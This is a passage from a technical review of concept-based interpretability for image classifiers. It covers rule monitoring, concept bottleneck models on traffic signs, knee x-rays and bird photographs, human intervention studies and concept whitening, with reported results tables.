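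This evidence is useful even when a network has good test results. Schwalbe gives the example of a detector that fails to associate heads with people. It will miss a person when only the head is visible, and a test set with few such scenes may not reveal the problem.

### From a concept to an enforced rule

Schwalbe and Schels propose a workflow of five steps:

1. Choose the concepts. Candidates are the categories used by programs that generate artificial street scenes, and concepts that probes have found in networks for similar tasks.
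2. Define a formal language with these concepts as its vocabulary, so that "head" and "pedestrian" each refer to a particular output of the network.
3. Write rules in this language. Some come from physics ("pedestrians usually don't fly"), some from how things are composed ("a head usually belongs to a pedestrian"), and others from required guarantees, such as detecting pedestrians equally well whatever the colour of their clothes.
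4. Verify the rules with a solver, a program that tries to prove a statement for a whole range of inputs.
5. If a rule fails, enforce it by retraining the network on counterexamples with a modified loss.

They also suggest cutting a network at its named outputs into smaller modules, which engineers could then verify separately.

Step 4 is difficult because the rule contains the word "usually". A statue also has a head, so the rule has exceptions, but a solver needs an exact statement. The problem with repairs arises in step 5, because the retrained network has to go through step 4 and all the other tests again.

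Schwalbe and Schels expected that a finished network could learn to output chosen concepts without losing accuracy. They based this on earlier work in which adding related concepts or rules to training had improved networks. Their own experiment addressed the more basic question of whether the concepts could be found at all.

### Finding the digits

Schwalbe and Schels used a small classifier that sorted 48-by-48-pixel images of German traffic signs into 15 classes with 98.2% accuracy. The concepts were the digits on speed-limit signs, which made up five of the classes. Because signs of the same kind look alike, they could label each digit's position once per kind of sign instead of in every image.

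The detector for a digit was a linear classifier that slid across the activations of the third convolutional layer. At each position, it used a window of activations 3 wide and 4 high to predict whether the digit was centred there. Earlier work had used a single position at a time, which covers too little of the picture to tell some digits apart. For example, the lower halves of a 3 and a 5 look the same.

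To score a detector, they enlarged its output to an estimated digit area and compared this with the true area:

overlap = (Σ M·T + 1) / (Σ (M + T − M·T) + 1)

Here M is the predicted area, T is the true area, and the sums are over the whole test set. The score is the shared area divided by the combined area, as in Bau and colleagues' work on single filters, with 1 added to both the numerator and the denominator.

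For the digit 3, the average scores over ten runs were:

| Loss used to train the detector | With pretraining | Without pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.473 | 0.094 |
| Squared error | 0.423 | 0.025 |
| Shared digit and background areas | 0.313 | 0.016 |
| The overlap score itself | 0.264 | 0.325 |

Pretraining here refers to the detector, not the sign classifier. Schwalbe and Schels first fitted the detector's weights to individual windows, half with the digit and half without, where it reached an average accuracy of 91%. They then trained it on whole pictures. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, pretraining made the score five times as high. The variance between runs was below 0.004, so chance can't explain a difference of that size.

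The starting point matters a lot, even though a linear detector with a cross-entropy loss has no poor solutions to get stuck in. Training can stop long before it reaches the best solution, and the best solution for cross-entropy may not have the best overlap. Schwalbe and Schels suspect that cross-entropy and squared error take too little account of how far a wrong detection is from the digit's true centre. Training directly on the overlap score avoids this, and it worked best without pretraining.

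In all the set-ups that worked, more than half of the detector's weights could be set to zero without lowering the score, and sometimes this improved it. Detecting the digit therefore took more than one neuron, but not the whole layer.

Schwalbe and Schels tested only whether the digits can be found. They did not retrain the classifier to represent them, so these digit detectors are probes, despite the words "concept enforcement" in the paper's title. Even at the best score, the detected and actual digit regions overlap in less than half of their combined area. They also ran no removal test to show whether the classifier uses the digits to recognise a speed limit. A footnote in the thesis says the retraining scheme "has not yet been experimentally verified".

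### Checking rules while the system runs

In the thesis, Schwalbe kept using detectors attached after training and improved them until they could find body parts in large object-detection networks. These detectors need few labelled examples and don't restrict the network's design. Schwalbe then used them to monitor rules, such as that a pixel showing an eye must belong to a person.

The monitor uses fuzzy logic, which replaces true and false with values between 0 and 1. In one common version, "and" multiplies the values and "not" subtracts a value from 1. If the eye detector gives 0.9 at some pixel and the network gives "person" 0.2, then "eye but no person" has the value 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The rule says this should not happen, so its value is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. The monitor can flag such a low value without access to the correct answer. Schwalbe reports that a single rule uncovered a substantial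 number of detection errors during operation.

The monitor can't catch a person whom both parts miss. With 0.1 for "eye" and 0.1 for "person", the rule's value is 0.91, because a rule of the form "if eye, then person" holds wherever there is no eye. A formal proof that the network never detects a head without a pedestrian has the same gap, since a network that detects neither would pass. The proof is evidence about people in the street only if there is separate evidence that the head detector works.

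### A safety argument with trained-in concepts

In *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation*, Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues (2024) put concept units inside the classifier. Their example is a system that hands control back to the driver when it detects a roadwork sign. They trained a concept bottleneck on the full German dataset, which has 43 classes of sign, using 43 concepts for colours, shapes, digits and symbols. The model rounds each unit's output to yes or no, and a small second network classifies the sign from these values alone.

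With such units, engineers can turn a requirement about signs into several requirements about concepts. For example, "detect roadwork signs" becomes a minimum detection rate for each of the white background, the red border, the triangle and the construction symbol. If the system misses a sign, they can see which concept it got wrong. They can also write rules for use on the road, such as requiring every sign to have exactly one main colour and one shape.

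Over 50 training runs, the bottleneck averaged 97.34% accuracy, compared with 99.06% for an ordinary network. On the 12,630 test pictures, that is about 336 errors instead of 119. Costa de Araujo and colleagues partly blame the rounding, which they chose so that the units wouldn't pass on unintended information, and they think better tuning could narrow the gap. Still, the result is evidence that named concepts reduce accuracy, at least when all the information has to go through them.

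They also compared errors in the concepts with errors in the final answer:

| | All concepts correct | At least one concept wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sign correct | 12,288 | 57 |
| Sign wrong | 0 | 285 |

The zero is less impressive than it looks, because each kind of sign has its own combination of concepts and the second network receives nothing else, so a given correct combination always leads to the same answer. Engineers could check the second network completely by running the 43 correct combinations through it. They can't check the first network, which turns pictures into concepts, in this way, and every wrong sign in the table involves an error there. Costa de Araujo and colleagues acknowledge that the first network can still be considered a black box.

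In the other 57 cases, which an ordinary accuracy test would count as successes, the model gave the right answer for partly wrong reasons. For example, it correctly identified a sign marking the end of an 80 km/h limit but also detected a red border that wasn't there, perhaps because of the dark background.

The rules for use on the road catch a wrong description only if it fits no sign. The model classified one priority-road sign as "no entry" after detecting no colour and no shape, which breaks two rules. But the best bottleneck model also missed one roadwork sign, while the best ordinary network missed none. It had detected the white background, the red border and the triangle but not the construction symbol. That combination correctly describes a yield sign, so it breaks no rule. The rules also miss the error on an ice warning that the model classified as "keep right", with seven concepts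 wrong, because a blue, round sign with an arrow is also valid.

Traffic signs are also an unusually easy case, because their designers built them from a short list of colours, shapes and symbols. Costa de Araujo and colleagues expect pedestrians to be much harder to describe. Concepts that often occur together are a further problem, because a unit meant to represent one may respond to another.

### Attacking the rules

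These results all come from ordinary test pictures, so they don't show how the units behave when someone tampers with the input. An adversarial attack searches for a tiny change to a picture that makes a network classify it differently. *Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth and Schwalbe, 2025) proposes searching instead for changes that break a rule, such as "red and octagonal implies stop sign". An ordinary attack on a stop sign succeeds if the network no longer detects a stop sign, even if it also no longer detects red. An attack on the rule succeeds only if the network still detects red and an octagon but doesn't detect a stop sign.

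Every attack of this kind is also an ordinary attack, but not the other way round, so Dankworth and Schwalbe can prove that the set of outputs to aim for is never larger than in an ordinary attack. They hope this will make the search faster and the examples more useful for retraining, but theirs is a position paper without experiments. The reverse rule, that something without eight sides is not a stop sign, could expose a failure that ordinary attacks can't, in which the network still gives the correct answer but its octagon detector no longer responds.

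An attack may succeed because the network produces the wrong output from correctly detected concepts or because the attack fools the concept detector, and its success alone doesn't show which. Dankworth and Schwalbe think detectors are probably the easier target, since they are already imperfect. In a safety case, a concept unit therefore needs its own robustness tests before anyone can rely on it to check the rest of the network.

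Dankworth and Schwalbe attach their detectors after training because engineers may not know in advance all the concepts they need, and building concepts in from the start can take a lot of labelled data. But if engineers retrain the network on the attacks, its activations change, and the detectors may stop working. Engineers could freeze the layers below the detectors, but this limits what retraining can repair. They could instead train the network and the detectors together, which is the enforcement that Schwalbe and Schels proposed in 2020 but did not test.

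## Clinical signs and bird attributes as a bottleneck layer

In 2020, Koh and colleagues trained whole networks to represent chosen concepts in two image tasks, with the concept units as a bottleneck. They also fit probes for the same concepts to an ordinary network, which allows a direct comparison.

### Three training schemes

Koh and colleagues trained the two parts of the model f(g(x)), the concept stage g and the answer stage f, in three ways. Every training image x comes with concept labels c and the correct answer y. With L_C for the concept loss (added up over the concepts), L_Y for the task loss and sums over the training images, the schemes are:

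| Scheme | Training of g | Training of f |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | minimise Σ L_C(g(x), c) | minimise Σ L_Y(f(c), y) |
| Sequential | the same | minimise Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y) with g fixed |
| Joint | minimise Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)] | the same sum, at the same time |

Suppose the "red wing" unit has the value 0.6 for a photograph of a red-winged blackbird. In the independent scheme, f trains on the label, 1, rather than the 0.6. In the sequential scheme, f trains on the 0.6 and can adapt to a unit that tends to be too low. In the joint scheme, training also uses the species error to adjust g, so it can move the 0.6 towards the label or towards any other value that helps identify the species. After training, all three models work the same way and need no concept labels.

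### Knee x-rays and bird photographs

The first task uses 36,369 knee x-rays from 4,172 people who had arthritis or were at risk of it. The model predicts the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a standard measure of severity, on a scale that Koh and colleagues shortened to 0 to 3. The 10 concepts are graded signs at different places in the knee: bone spurs, narrowing of the joint space and hardening of the bone. Radiologists use such signs to determine the grade, so the concept values should nearly determine it too. Koh and colleagues left out eight rarer signs, each absent from at least 95% of the training x-rays, because the network had too few examples to learn them and because including them made the predicted grades less accurate.

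The second task is to identify which of 200 bird species appears in each of 11,788 photographs. The concepts are 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as the colour of the wing or the shape of the beak. Each label came from a single online worker who was not a bird expert, and workers often disagreed about similar attributes. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wing", they gave that label to all of them.

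Both sets of labels are more closely tied to the answer than real observations would be. Radiologists assessed most of the signs only in people who had at some point reached grade 2 on the original five-step scale in at least one knee. Everyone else has a zero in the data, so a zero can mean either that the sign was absent or that nobody checked. The bird labels describe the species rather than the individual photograph. Female red-winged blackbirds are brown and streaked, but if most of the photographs show males, the majority vote labels the females with the males' attributes.

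### Errors on the tasks

The x-ray figures below are root mean squared errors. Errors for the grade are in points on the 0-to-3 scale, and errors for the concepts are in standard deviations, so always guessing the average for a concept would give about 1. The bird figures are error rates for species and for attribute values.

| Model | X-ray grade | X-ray concepts | Bird species | Bird concepts |
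|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 0.529 | 0.240 | 0.034 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.527 | 0.243 | 0.034 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 0.543 | 0.199 | 0.031 |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) | 0.175 | 0.093 (probe) |
| Standard network with extra concept outputs | 0.425 | – | 0.162 | – |

On the x-rays, the bottleneck doesn't reduce accuracy, and two of the schemes are slightly more accurate than the standard network. On the birds, every bottleneck is less accurate than the standard network. The joint one makes 2.4 more errors per hundred photographs, and the other two make between six and seven more. The joint bottleneck's smaller loss of accuracy may be partly due to leakage, which is information in a unit's value beyond its concept label. The network with extra concept outputs is the most accurate on the birds, but it doesn't allow corrections.

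On the x-rays, the sequential bottleneck model matched the standard network with about a quarter of the training data. On the birds, the joint bottleneck model did slightly better than the standard network only when both were trained on little data.

Koh and colleagues worked out a simple case in which a bottleneck should help. Suppose the input consists of d numbers, each of the k concepts is a weighted sum of them plus noise with variance σ_C², and the answer is a weighted sum of the concepts plus noise with variance σ_Y². A model's excess error is its mean squared error minus that of the best possible predictor. As the number of training examples grows, the ratio of the two models' excess errors has an upper bound:

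excess error of independent bottleneck / excess error of standard model ≤ ((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

With d = 1000, k = 10, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, the bound is (0.01 + 0.1) / 1.1 = 0.1, so the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the excess error.

The standard model has a larger excess error because it has to estimate 1,000 weights from answers that contain both kinds of noise. With 100,000 examples, that error is about 1,000 × 1.1 / 100,000 = 0.011. The first half of the bottleneck also has to estimate 1,000 weights per concept, but it is affected only by the concept noise, which adds about 1,000 × 0.1 / 100,000 = 0.001. The larger task noise affects only the 10 weights of f and adds about 10 × 1 / 100,000 = 0.0001. Most of the advantage disappears if the concept labels are the noisier part, since swapping the two variances raises the bound to 0.91.

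The bound can never exceed 1, because the derivation assumes that the answer depends on the input only through the listed concepts. The derivation also gives the bottleneck two sets of examples, one with concept labels and one with answers, while the standard model gets one set. The bound therefore can't explain cases like the birds, where the bottleneck is less accurate.

### Changed backgrounds

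A standard network may identify a bird partly from its background. To test whether a bottleneck reduces this, Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training images, each species appeared against one kind of background, such as forest paths for black-billed cuckoos. For the test images, the researchers shuffled which background went with which species, so the cuckoos appeared in coffee shops.

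The standard network got the species wrong 62.7% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent bottlenecks and 49.6% for the sequential one. During training, the background predicted the species perfectly, but it was a poor guide to whether a bird had black wings, because many species have them and so they appeared in front of many backgrounds.

The bottlenecks still misidentified almost half of the birds and got about 7% of the attribute values wrong, twice the rate for ordinary photographs. The protection also depends on which concepts are chosen. If all the web-footed species had been on beaches in training, the "webbed feet" unit could have ended up detecting beaches instead. Koh and colleagues stress that they would not expect an arbitrary list of concepts to make a model more robust.

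### The gap between bottlenecks and probes

For the x-rays, Koh and colleagues fit linear probes at several depths of the standard network and kept the best one. Its average error was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck units, and its average correlation with the radiologists' labels was 0.72, compared with 0.84 for the units. For the birds, the probes got 9% of the attribute values wrong and the units got 3% wrong. Probes on a self-explaining network, which is meant to learn interpretable features without concept labels, did no better on the x-rays than probes on the standard network.

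Developers who want accurate concept readings and have concept labels for all their training images should therefore use the labels during training. But the result doesn't show that the standard network failed to learn the concepts. Training with concept labels adjusted the layers of g to match them, whereas the probe could only reweight the activations of a network already trained for a different objective.

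The bird labels allow a rough check on how much the probes missed. All birds of a species have the same labels, so knowing the species is enough to look up all 112 attributes. The standard network identifies the species correctly for 82.5% of the birds. If each wrongly predicted species differed from the right one in a fifth of its attributes (an invented figure), looking up the attributes of the predicted species would give an error of 0.175 × 0.2, or 3.5%, about the same as the bottleneck's. So the standard network probably contains much of the information that the probes missed, but in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

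The comparison also changes two things at once, because the bottleneck model is trained with concept labels and has a layer that restricts what reaches the output. The standard network with extra concept outputs is trained with the labels but lacks that layer, so its concept error would show how much of the gap comes from the labels alone. Koh and colleagues compared only its task error.

Later results suggest that the gap varies a lot between datasets. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared joint bottlenecks with linear probes that they fit on a smaller, separate set of labelled examples. Their main measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a classifier gives a random example with the concept a higher score than a random example without it, so guessing gives 0.5:

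| Data | Probe | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 0.716 | 0.837 |
| Animals, 85 attributes | 0.991 | 0.993 |
| Chest x-rays, 13 findings | 0.743 | 0.744 |

The tie between the bottleneck and the probe on the chest x-rays depends partly on the measure. The bottleneck scored 0.224 and the probe 0.170 on another measure, which gives more weight to finding rare concepts without false alarms.

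### Correcting a concept

Koh and colleagues consider intervention the main advantage of a bottleneck over a probe. In their x-ray test, a program replaced the model's value for a sign with the radiologist's and let f recompute the grade. It started with the sign whose correction had helped most on a separate set of x-rays. Correcting two of the ten signs reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Most of the signs had been read by only one radiologist, so Koh and colleagues suggest that a radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone. They say only a study with people could establish this.

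Corrections help some training schemes more than others. The independent bottleneck was slightly worse than the other two without corrections, but better when the program replaced all ten values. Its f was trained on true labels, which are what a correction supplies. The other two schemes trained f on the outputs of g, so a true label can be an unusual input for it. The choice of scheme therefore depends on how often developers expect people to make corrections.

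Corrections can do harm if λ is too small. Koh and colleagues trained a joint x-ray model with λ = 0.01 instead of 1, and its error rose slightly when the program entered the true values. Its units had drifted away from their labels during training. If f has learned to treat a high value on the "bone spur" unit as a sign of general wear of the joint, entering the correct value for bone spurs gives f the wrong information. The safe range for λ differs between tasks. Koh and colleagues chose 0.01 for the birds, where the loss has a different form and covers 112 concepts.

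Accurate concept units don't guarantee that corrections will work well. When Koh and colleagues replaced the three-layer f of the x-ray model with a single weighted sum, the errors before correction stayed about the same, but corrections helped less. They could not explain why. This matters because developers often choose a weighted sum for f to make the model easier to understand.

Correcting the bird models was more complicated because, in the sequential and joint versions, f receives a raw score for each attribute, which can be any number, rather than a probability. There is no true raw score to enter, so Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the scores on the training data for "yes" and the 5th percentile for "no". They also built a joint model that passes on probabilities, which people can overwrite directly. Corrections worked better in that model, but without them its species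 error rate was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the joint model that passes on raw scores.

The program corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, and only if that part of the bird was visible. The error fell substantially, but only after the program had corrected several groups, partly because it chose them at random. These results are optimistic, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge, because the simulated helper never makes a mistake and takes its answers from the species labels. For a photograph of a female red-winged blackbird, it may enter the male's black and red wing colours, which are wrong for the photograph but strongly suggest the species.

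Correct information can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. In a bird experiment from *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), corrections raised accuracy from 76.46% to 83.16%. They fixed about 61% of the errors but made about 10% of the right answers wrong, for a net gain of 388 correctly classified photographs. A control with shuffled concept labels indicated that the gain depended on what the units meant, not just on how many values were raised.

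### Correcting a network through a probe

Koh and colleagues argued that probes don't allow corrections like these, because it is unclear how to change a network's activations so that only one concept changes. Laguna and colleagues found a partial way around this. They fit a probe q to the activations z of a finished network and then search for new activations z′ that minimise

λ × L_C(q(z′), c′) + distance(z, z′)

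where c′ holds the concept values that the user wants. A large λ makes the probe's reading agree with the user, and the second term keeps the activations close to the original ones. The remaining layers then compute a new answer from z′.

The two-neuron example from the section on probes shows the difficulty. A red wing raises neuron 1 by 2 and leaves neuron 2, the brightness, unchanged. Photograph D has activations of (4, 4) and a probe score of −1. Editing the activations to the nearest point with a score of 1 gives (5, 3). But a red wing in the same light would give (6, 4), so the edit has the same effect as adding a red wing and darkening the photograph. If later layers use the brightness, the answer may change because of the darkening rather than the red wing.

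Such edits improved the answers of ordinary networks on the artificial data, the animals and the birds. On the artificial data with a complete list of concepts, though, they worked much better in bottlenecks. They had no useful effect on two sets of chest x-rays, where the task was to predict whether the radiologist's report contained any finding and the concepts were the findings themselves. A correct list of findings should almost determine the correct answer, so the failure suggests that the network's answer didn't depend much on the directions the probes had found. The choice of distance also matters, since edits that used a measure based on the angle between activations made the answers on the animals slightly worse.

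Laguna and colleagues then kept the probe and the earlier layers fixed and retrained the layers after the probe to give the right answer from the edited activations. Corrections now worked on the chest x-rays, and they worked better than in a bottleneck. Even without corrections, the retrained network's AUROC for the answer was 0.808, compared with 0.789 for the original network and 0.765 for the bottleneck. This result weakens the claim that only a designated unit can support corrections. The retraining used concept labels for only a small set of examples. On the artificial data, it still had a clear effect when they cut that set to 0.5% of its original size. A user still has no guarantee that an edit changes only the intended concept.

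### Choosing which concept to check

A doctor or birder won't check 112 values for each image. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, therefore developed a method that selects the most useful concept to ask about for each image. It gives every unchecked concept a score,

score = α × uncertainty + β × influence − γ × cost

and asks a person about the concept with the highest score. It then enters the answer and calculates the scores again. The three weights come from a small set of labelled examples.

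Uncertainty is the entropy of the unit's prediction. A probability of 0.5 has an entropy of 0.69, and a probability of 0.95 has an entropy of 0.20. Influence is the expected change in the probability of the model's current answer. Suppose the model gives Brewer's blackbird a probability of 0.6 and "red wing" a probability of 0.5. If the probability of Brewer's blackbird would be 0.1 with a red wing and 0.7 without one, its expected value is 0.4. This is 0.2 below the current 0.6, so the influence is 0.2.

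This definition of influence has a weakness because it averages the outcomes before taking the difference. With possible outcomes of 0.3 and 0.9, the average is 0.6 and the influence is zero, although the answer would matter a lot. The uncertainty term partly makes up for this, and in tests on the birds, combining the two terms worked better than using either alone.

Chauhan and colleagues tested the method on the birds, the knee x-rays and a set of chest x-rays. It clearly beat both random questions and a fixed order like the one Koh and colleagues had used. The size of the gain is less clear because, for five questions, the abstract gives 5–10% over competing methods, while the results section gives 20–25% over any fixed order. On the chest x-rays, they also set costs of 1, 3 or 10 depending on how much expertise a finding requires, and taking these into account improved accuracy for the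 same total cost. A procedure that used the correct diagnosis or species to choose its questions did noticeably better than their method, so there is room for improvement.

No people took part in these tests. A simulated helper answered from the labels for the species, so it could supply attributes that were hard to see in the photograph. For one photograph, the method selected the colour under the tail, which was in shadow, and the shape of the wing, although the wings were closed. Chauhan and colleagues present this as a strength, because the network can't work out these attributes by itself, but a birder looking at the same photograph may not be able to either.

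*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) compares more rules for choosing concepts and weighs their benefit against the computation they require, since a rule that estimates the effect on the answer has to run f for every candidate. Laguna and colleagues found that starting with the most uncertain concepts beat a random order on the animal data. It made no difference on their artificial data, where all the concepts were about equally hard to predict and equally useful.

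People would also have to make fewer corrections if each one could help with later images. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) adds a memory of past mistakes to the model. If a new image is similar to one that somebody has corrected, the model can flag it for checking or apply the old correction.

### Studies with people

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) replaced the simulated helper with real users. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten pictures of skin conditions with the help of a bottleneck model, which was right on seven of the ten. They could adjust the model's 22 clinical signs with sliders. Seven participants did so, making 93 changes, but only 14 of these altered the model's diagnosis. Participants who made changes were right 78.6%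 of the time and the others 78.0%, a negligible difference in such a small group.

In a second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that read the cards from a picture and suggested a move. Some could change the model's reading of the cards. When they did, they agreed with the model more often, but their moves were not significantly better. Furby and colleagues saw signs that participants trusted the model too much.

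Furby and colleagues also found that people's corrections usually made the concept values more accurate but mostly didn't improve the model's answers. The exception was a blackjack model that the researchers had deliberately made worse at recognising some cards. People tend to correct the concepts that matter to them, and those concepts may have little effect on the model's answers. A simulated helper avoids this problem by entering true values in the most useful order.

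Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran a much larger test, with 705 participants after exclusions. In one study, participants judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, they identified photographs as one of two species of sparrow. Each participant judged ten items, and the model was right on exactly eight of them. Bogani and colleagues randomly assigned almost all participants to one of four levels of support, with these results:

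| Support | Emails, correct | Sparrows, correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The answer and six concepts that participants could switch on or off | 83% | 83% |

For the emails, all three kinds of support helped, with no significant difference between them. For the sparrows, only the two versions with concepts were significantly better than no support, but neither was significantly better than the answer alone. The clearest sign that concepts help people notice mistakes is that participants who saw the concepts but could not change them were right on 68% of the emails the model got wrong, compared with 55% for participants who saw only the answer.

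Participants mostly used the switches as intended. For the sparrows, they changed 33% of the concepts that the model got wrong and 5% of those it got right. For the emails, they changed 22% and 9%. Participants were right on 88% of the sparrows for which they changed a concept and 79% of the others, but the emails showed no such difference.

About a third of the participants with switches never used them. Excluding them raises accuracy on the sparrows to 86%, significantly better than the 79% with the answer alone, though only just (p = 0.049). This is the main evidence that being able to correct concepts helps more than an unexplained answer, and it is weak because participants who used the switches may have been more careful, and there was no way to remove the less careful people from the other group. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion didn't produce a comparable gain with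 the emails, but being careful may matter more with unfamiliar birds than with emails.

The researchers conclude that bottlenecks help most when people find the task difficult, can easily recognise the concepts and actually use the switches. The two studies can't separate the effects of these conditions because their tasks differed in several ways. The email model was also poor at detecting two of its six concepts, finding only 24% of the requests for a reply and 7% of the attachments that the sender wanted opened in its test emails. Two of the researchers labelled the concepts by hand and at first agreed on 74% of the email labels and 90% of the sparrow labels.

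The model's concept detectors were separate classifiers on top of a frozen, pretrained network, so they were probes. The model was a bottleneck only because it predicted the answer from their outputs. Any benefit in these studies therefore came from making the answer depend on a few named values, and didn't require training the network to represent those values.

Wrong concepts may also lead people to reject correct answers. Bogani and colleagues counted the wrong concepts displayed for sparrows that the model had identified correctly. Participants who couldn't change the concepts tended to follow the model less often when more concepts were wrong, while those who could change them did not. The trends differed significantly between the groups, but neither trend was significant on its own, and no item had more than two wrong concepts.

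## Object axes in a scene classifier: concept whitening

An axis aligned with a concept leaves the rest of its layer free to represent other things, unlike a bottleneck. In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) changed the coordinates of one layer in networks that recognise scenes until object concepts like "airplane" and "bed" lay along its axes.

### Why directions found after training can mislead

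A simple way to look for a concept in a trained network is to average the activations for pictures that show it and take the direction from zero to that average. Chen and colleagues describe two ways this can fail. If all the activations lie far from zero, the directions for all concepts point towards the same region. If the neurons are correlated, the activations form an elongated cloud, and two unrelated concepts at the same end of it have similar directions.

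An invented example with two neurons and four photographs has both problems:

| Photograph | Activations | Centred | Whitened | Rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | (12, 11) | (2, 1) | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Bed | (11, 12) | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Lake | (8, 9) | (−2, −1) | (−1, 1) | (−1.41, 0) |
| Street | (9, 8) | (−1, −2) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |

The raw activations of the airplane have a cosine similarity of 0.996 with those of the bed and 0.995 with those of the lake, so raw similarity barely distinguishes the concepts. Subtracting the average, (10, 10), makes the airplane and the lake point in opposite directions, but the airplane and the bed still have a similarity of 0.8. Batch normalisation, which most image networks already contain, would not help further, because it centres each neuron and gives all neurons the same spread, and these two neurons already have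 the same spread.

A concept activation vector comes from a fitted classifier rather than an average, and here it errs in the opposite direction. The classifier that separates the airplane from the other three photographs by the widest margin has the direction (2, −1), and the one for the bed has (−1, 2). Their similarity is −0.8. Both classifiers label all four photographs correctly, but moving the activations towards "airplane" lowers the reading for "bed", as if the two concepts were opposites. In the last column of the table, the average and the classifier give the same direction for each concept, and the directions for the two concepts are at right angles.

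### Whitening and rotation

Whitening changes the coordinates so that every axis has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and no two axes are correlated. In the example, this means taking the sum of the two centred activations and their difference (neuron 2 minus neuron 1), then dividing each by its standard deviation, which is 3 for the sum and 1 for the difference. The general formula is

ψ(Z) = W(Z − μ), with WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

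where Z holds the activations, μ is their average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of neurons varies together. Many matrices W satisfy the condition, because whitened data stay whitened however they are rotated. Chen and colleagues use this freedom to choose a rotation Q that places the concepts on the axes. The module's output is Qᵀψ(Z), and Q should maximise

Σⱼ (average of qⱼ · ψ(z) over the pictures of concept j), subject to QᵀQ = I

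Here qⱼ, column j of Q, is the axis for concept j. The condition keeps the axes at length one and at right angles to each other. In the example, the rotation raises the total from 2 to 2.83, the largest value possible with these lengths.

Training alternates between scenes and pictures of the concepts. For 20 steps, the network learns to classify scenes while Q stays fixed. The next step updates only Q, using a batch of pictures for each concept. These pictures can come from a separate dataset, so nobody has to label the airplanes or beds in the scenes.

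An ordinary training step would add a small correction to each number in Q, which would stretch the axes and tilt them towards each other. The program therefore uses a different update, the Cayley transform:

Q ← (I + (η/2)A)⁻¹ (I − (η/2)A) Q, with A = GQᵀ − QGᵀ

G is the gradient of the negative of the total above, and η is the step size. Because swapping the rows and columns of A only reverses its sign, the factor in front of Q is a rotation. With η = 0.1, the first update in the example turns both axes about 11 degrees towards their concepts and raises the total from 2 to 2.36.

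In concept whitening, the concept labels change only Q, whereas with a concept loss they also change the earlier layers. Here the earlier layers learn from the scene labels, under the constraint that whitening imposes. A whitened axis is therefore closer to a probe than it may seem, except that the later layers receive its output and learn to use it.

### Why the rotation adds no bottleneck

A layer with 512 neurons still has 512 axes after the module. With three concepts, three axes represent them and the other 509 can carry anything. A rotation loses no information, since the opposite rotation restores the original values. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) uses this to map a finished network's activations through a rotation matrix and back without changing any decision. Whitening is also reversible as long as the activations vary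 in every direction. The rotation in concept whitening is chosen to align each concept with a single axis, unlike the random rotation that Bau and colleagues used to move concepts off single neurons in AlexNet.

The later layers still need some retraining, because the next step in these networks usually replaces negative values with zero, and the result depends on the directions of the axes. Chen and colleagues replaced one batch normalisation layer in a trained network with their module, then trained the network for one more epoch, a single pass through the data.

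Other axes may still carry information about a named concept, because whitening removes only linear relationships between axes. In the example, the two rotated axes have a correlation of zero, but whenever the airplane axis is at 1.41 or −1.41, the bed axis is at 0. A nonlinear classifier could use this relationship.

### Accuracy on scenes

The main task was to sort the photographs of the Places365 dataset into 365 kinds of scene. The concepts came from MS COCO, a dataset with boxes drawn around 80 kinds of object, and each concept's pictures were crops of these boxes. Each network learned three randomly chosen concepts. Averaged over five runs and over different positions for the module, the accuracies were:

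| Network | Original | With concept whitening |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6% | 53.3% |
| ResNet18 | 54.5% | 53.9% |
| ResNet50 | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| DenseNet161 | 55.3% | 55.5% |

The differences are all below one percentage point, and the small gains may come from the extra epoch rather than from whitening. Raising the number of concepts from three to nine lowered ResNet18's accuracy by less than half a point. But nine is a small share of the axes, so these results don't show how naming most of them would affect accuracy.

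### What the axes respond to

Naming an axis after a concept doesn't make a layer capable of representing that concept. In ResNet18's 16th layer, the pictures with the highest values on the "airplane" axis show airplanes, but in the second layer they show white or grey objects on a blue background, and the "bed" axis responds to warm colours. A photograph of a sunset ranks low for "airplane" in the second layer and higher in later layers, perhaps because the network associates airplanes with sky. Chen and colleagues present comparing layers in this way as a means of following how a network builds up a concept. But what the early axes seem to detect also depends on how the researchers combine an axis's values at many positions into one score. When they used the maximum instead of a mixture of maximum and average, the second-layer "bed" axis responded to boundaries between colours.

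They measured the purity of an axis by its AUC (another name for the AUROC) for telling pictures of the concept from pictures of the other 79 objects:

| Concept | Second layer | 16th layer |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 0.818 | 0.993 |
| Bed | 0.692 | 0.906 |
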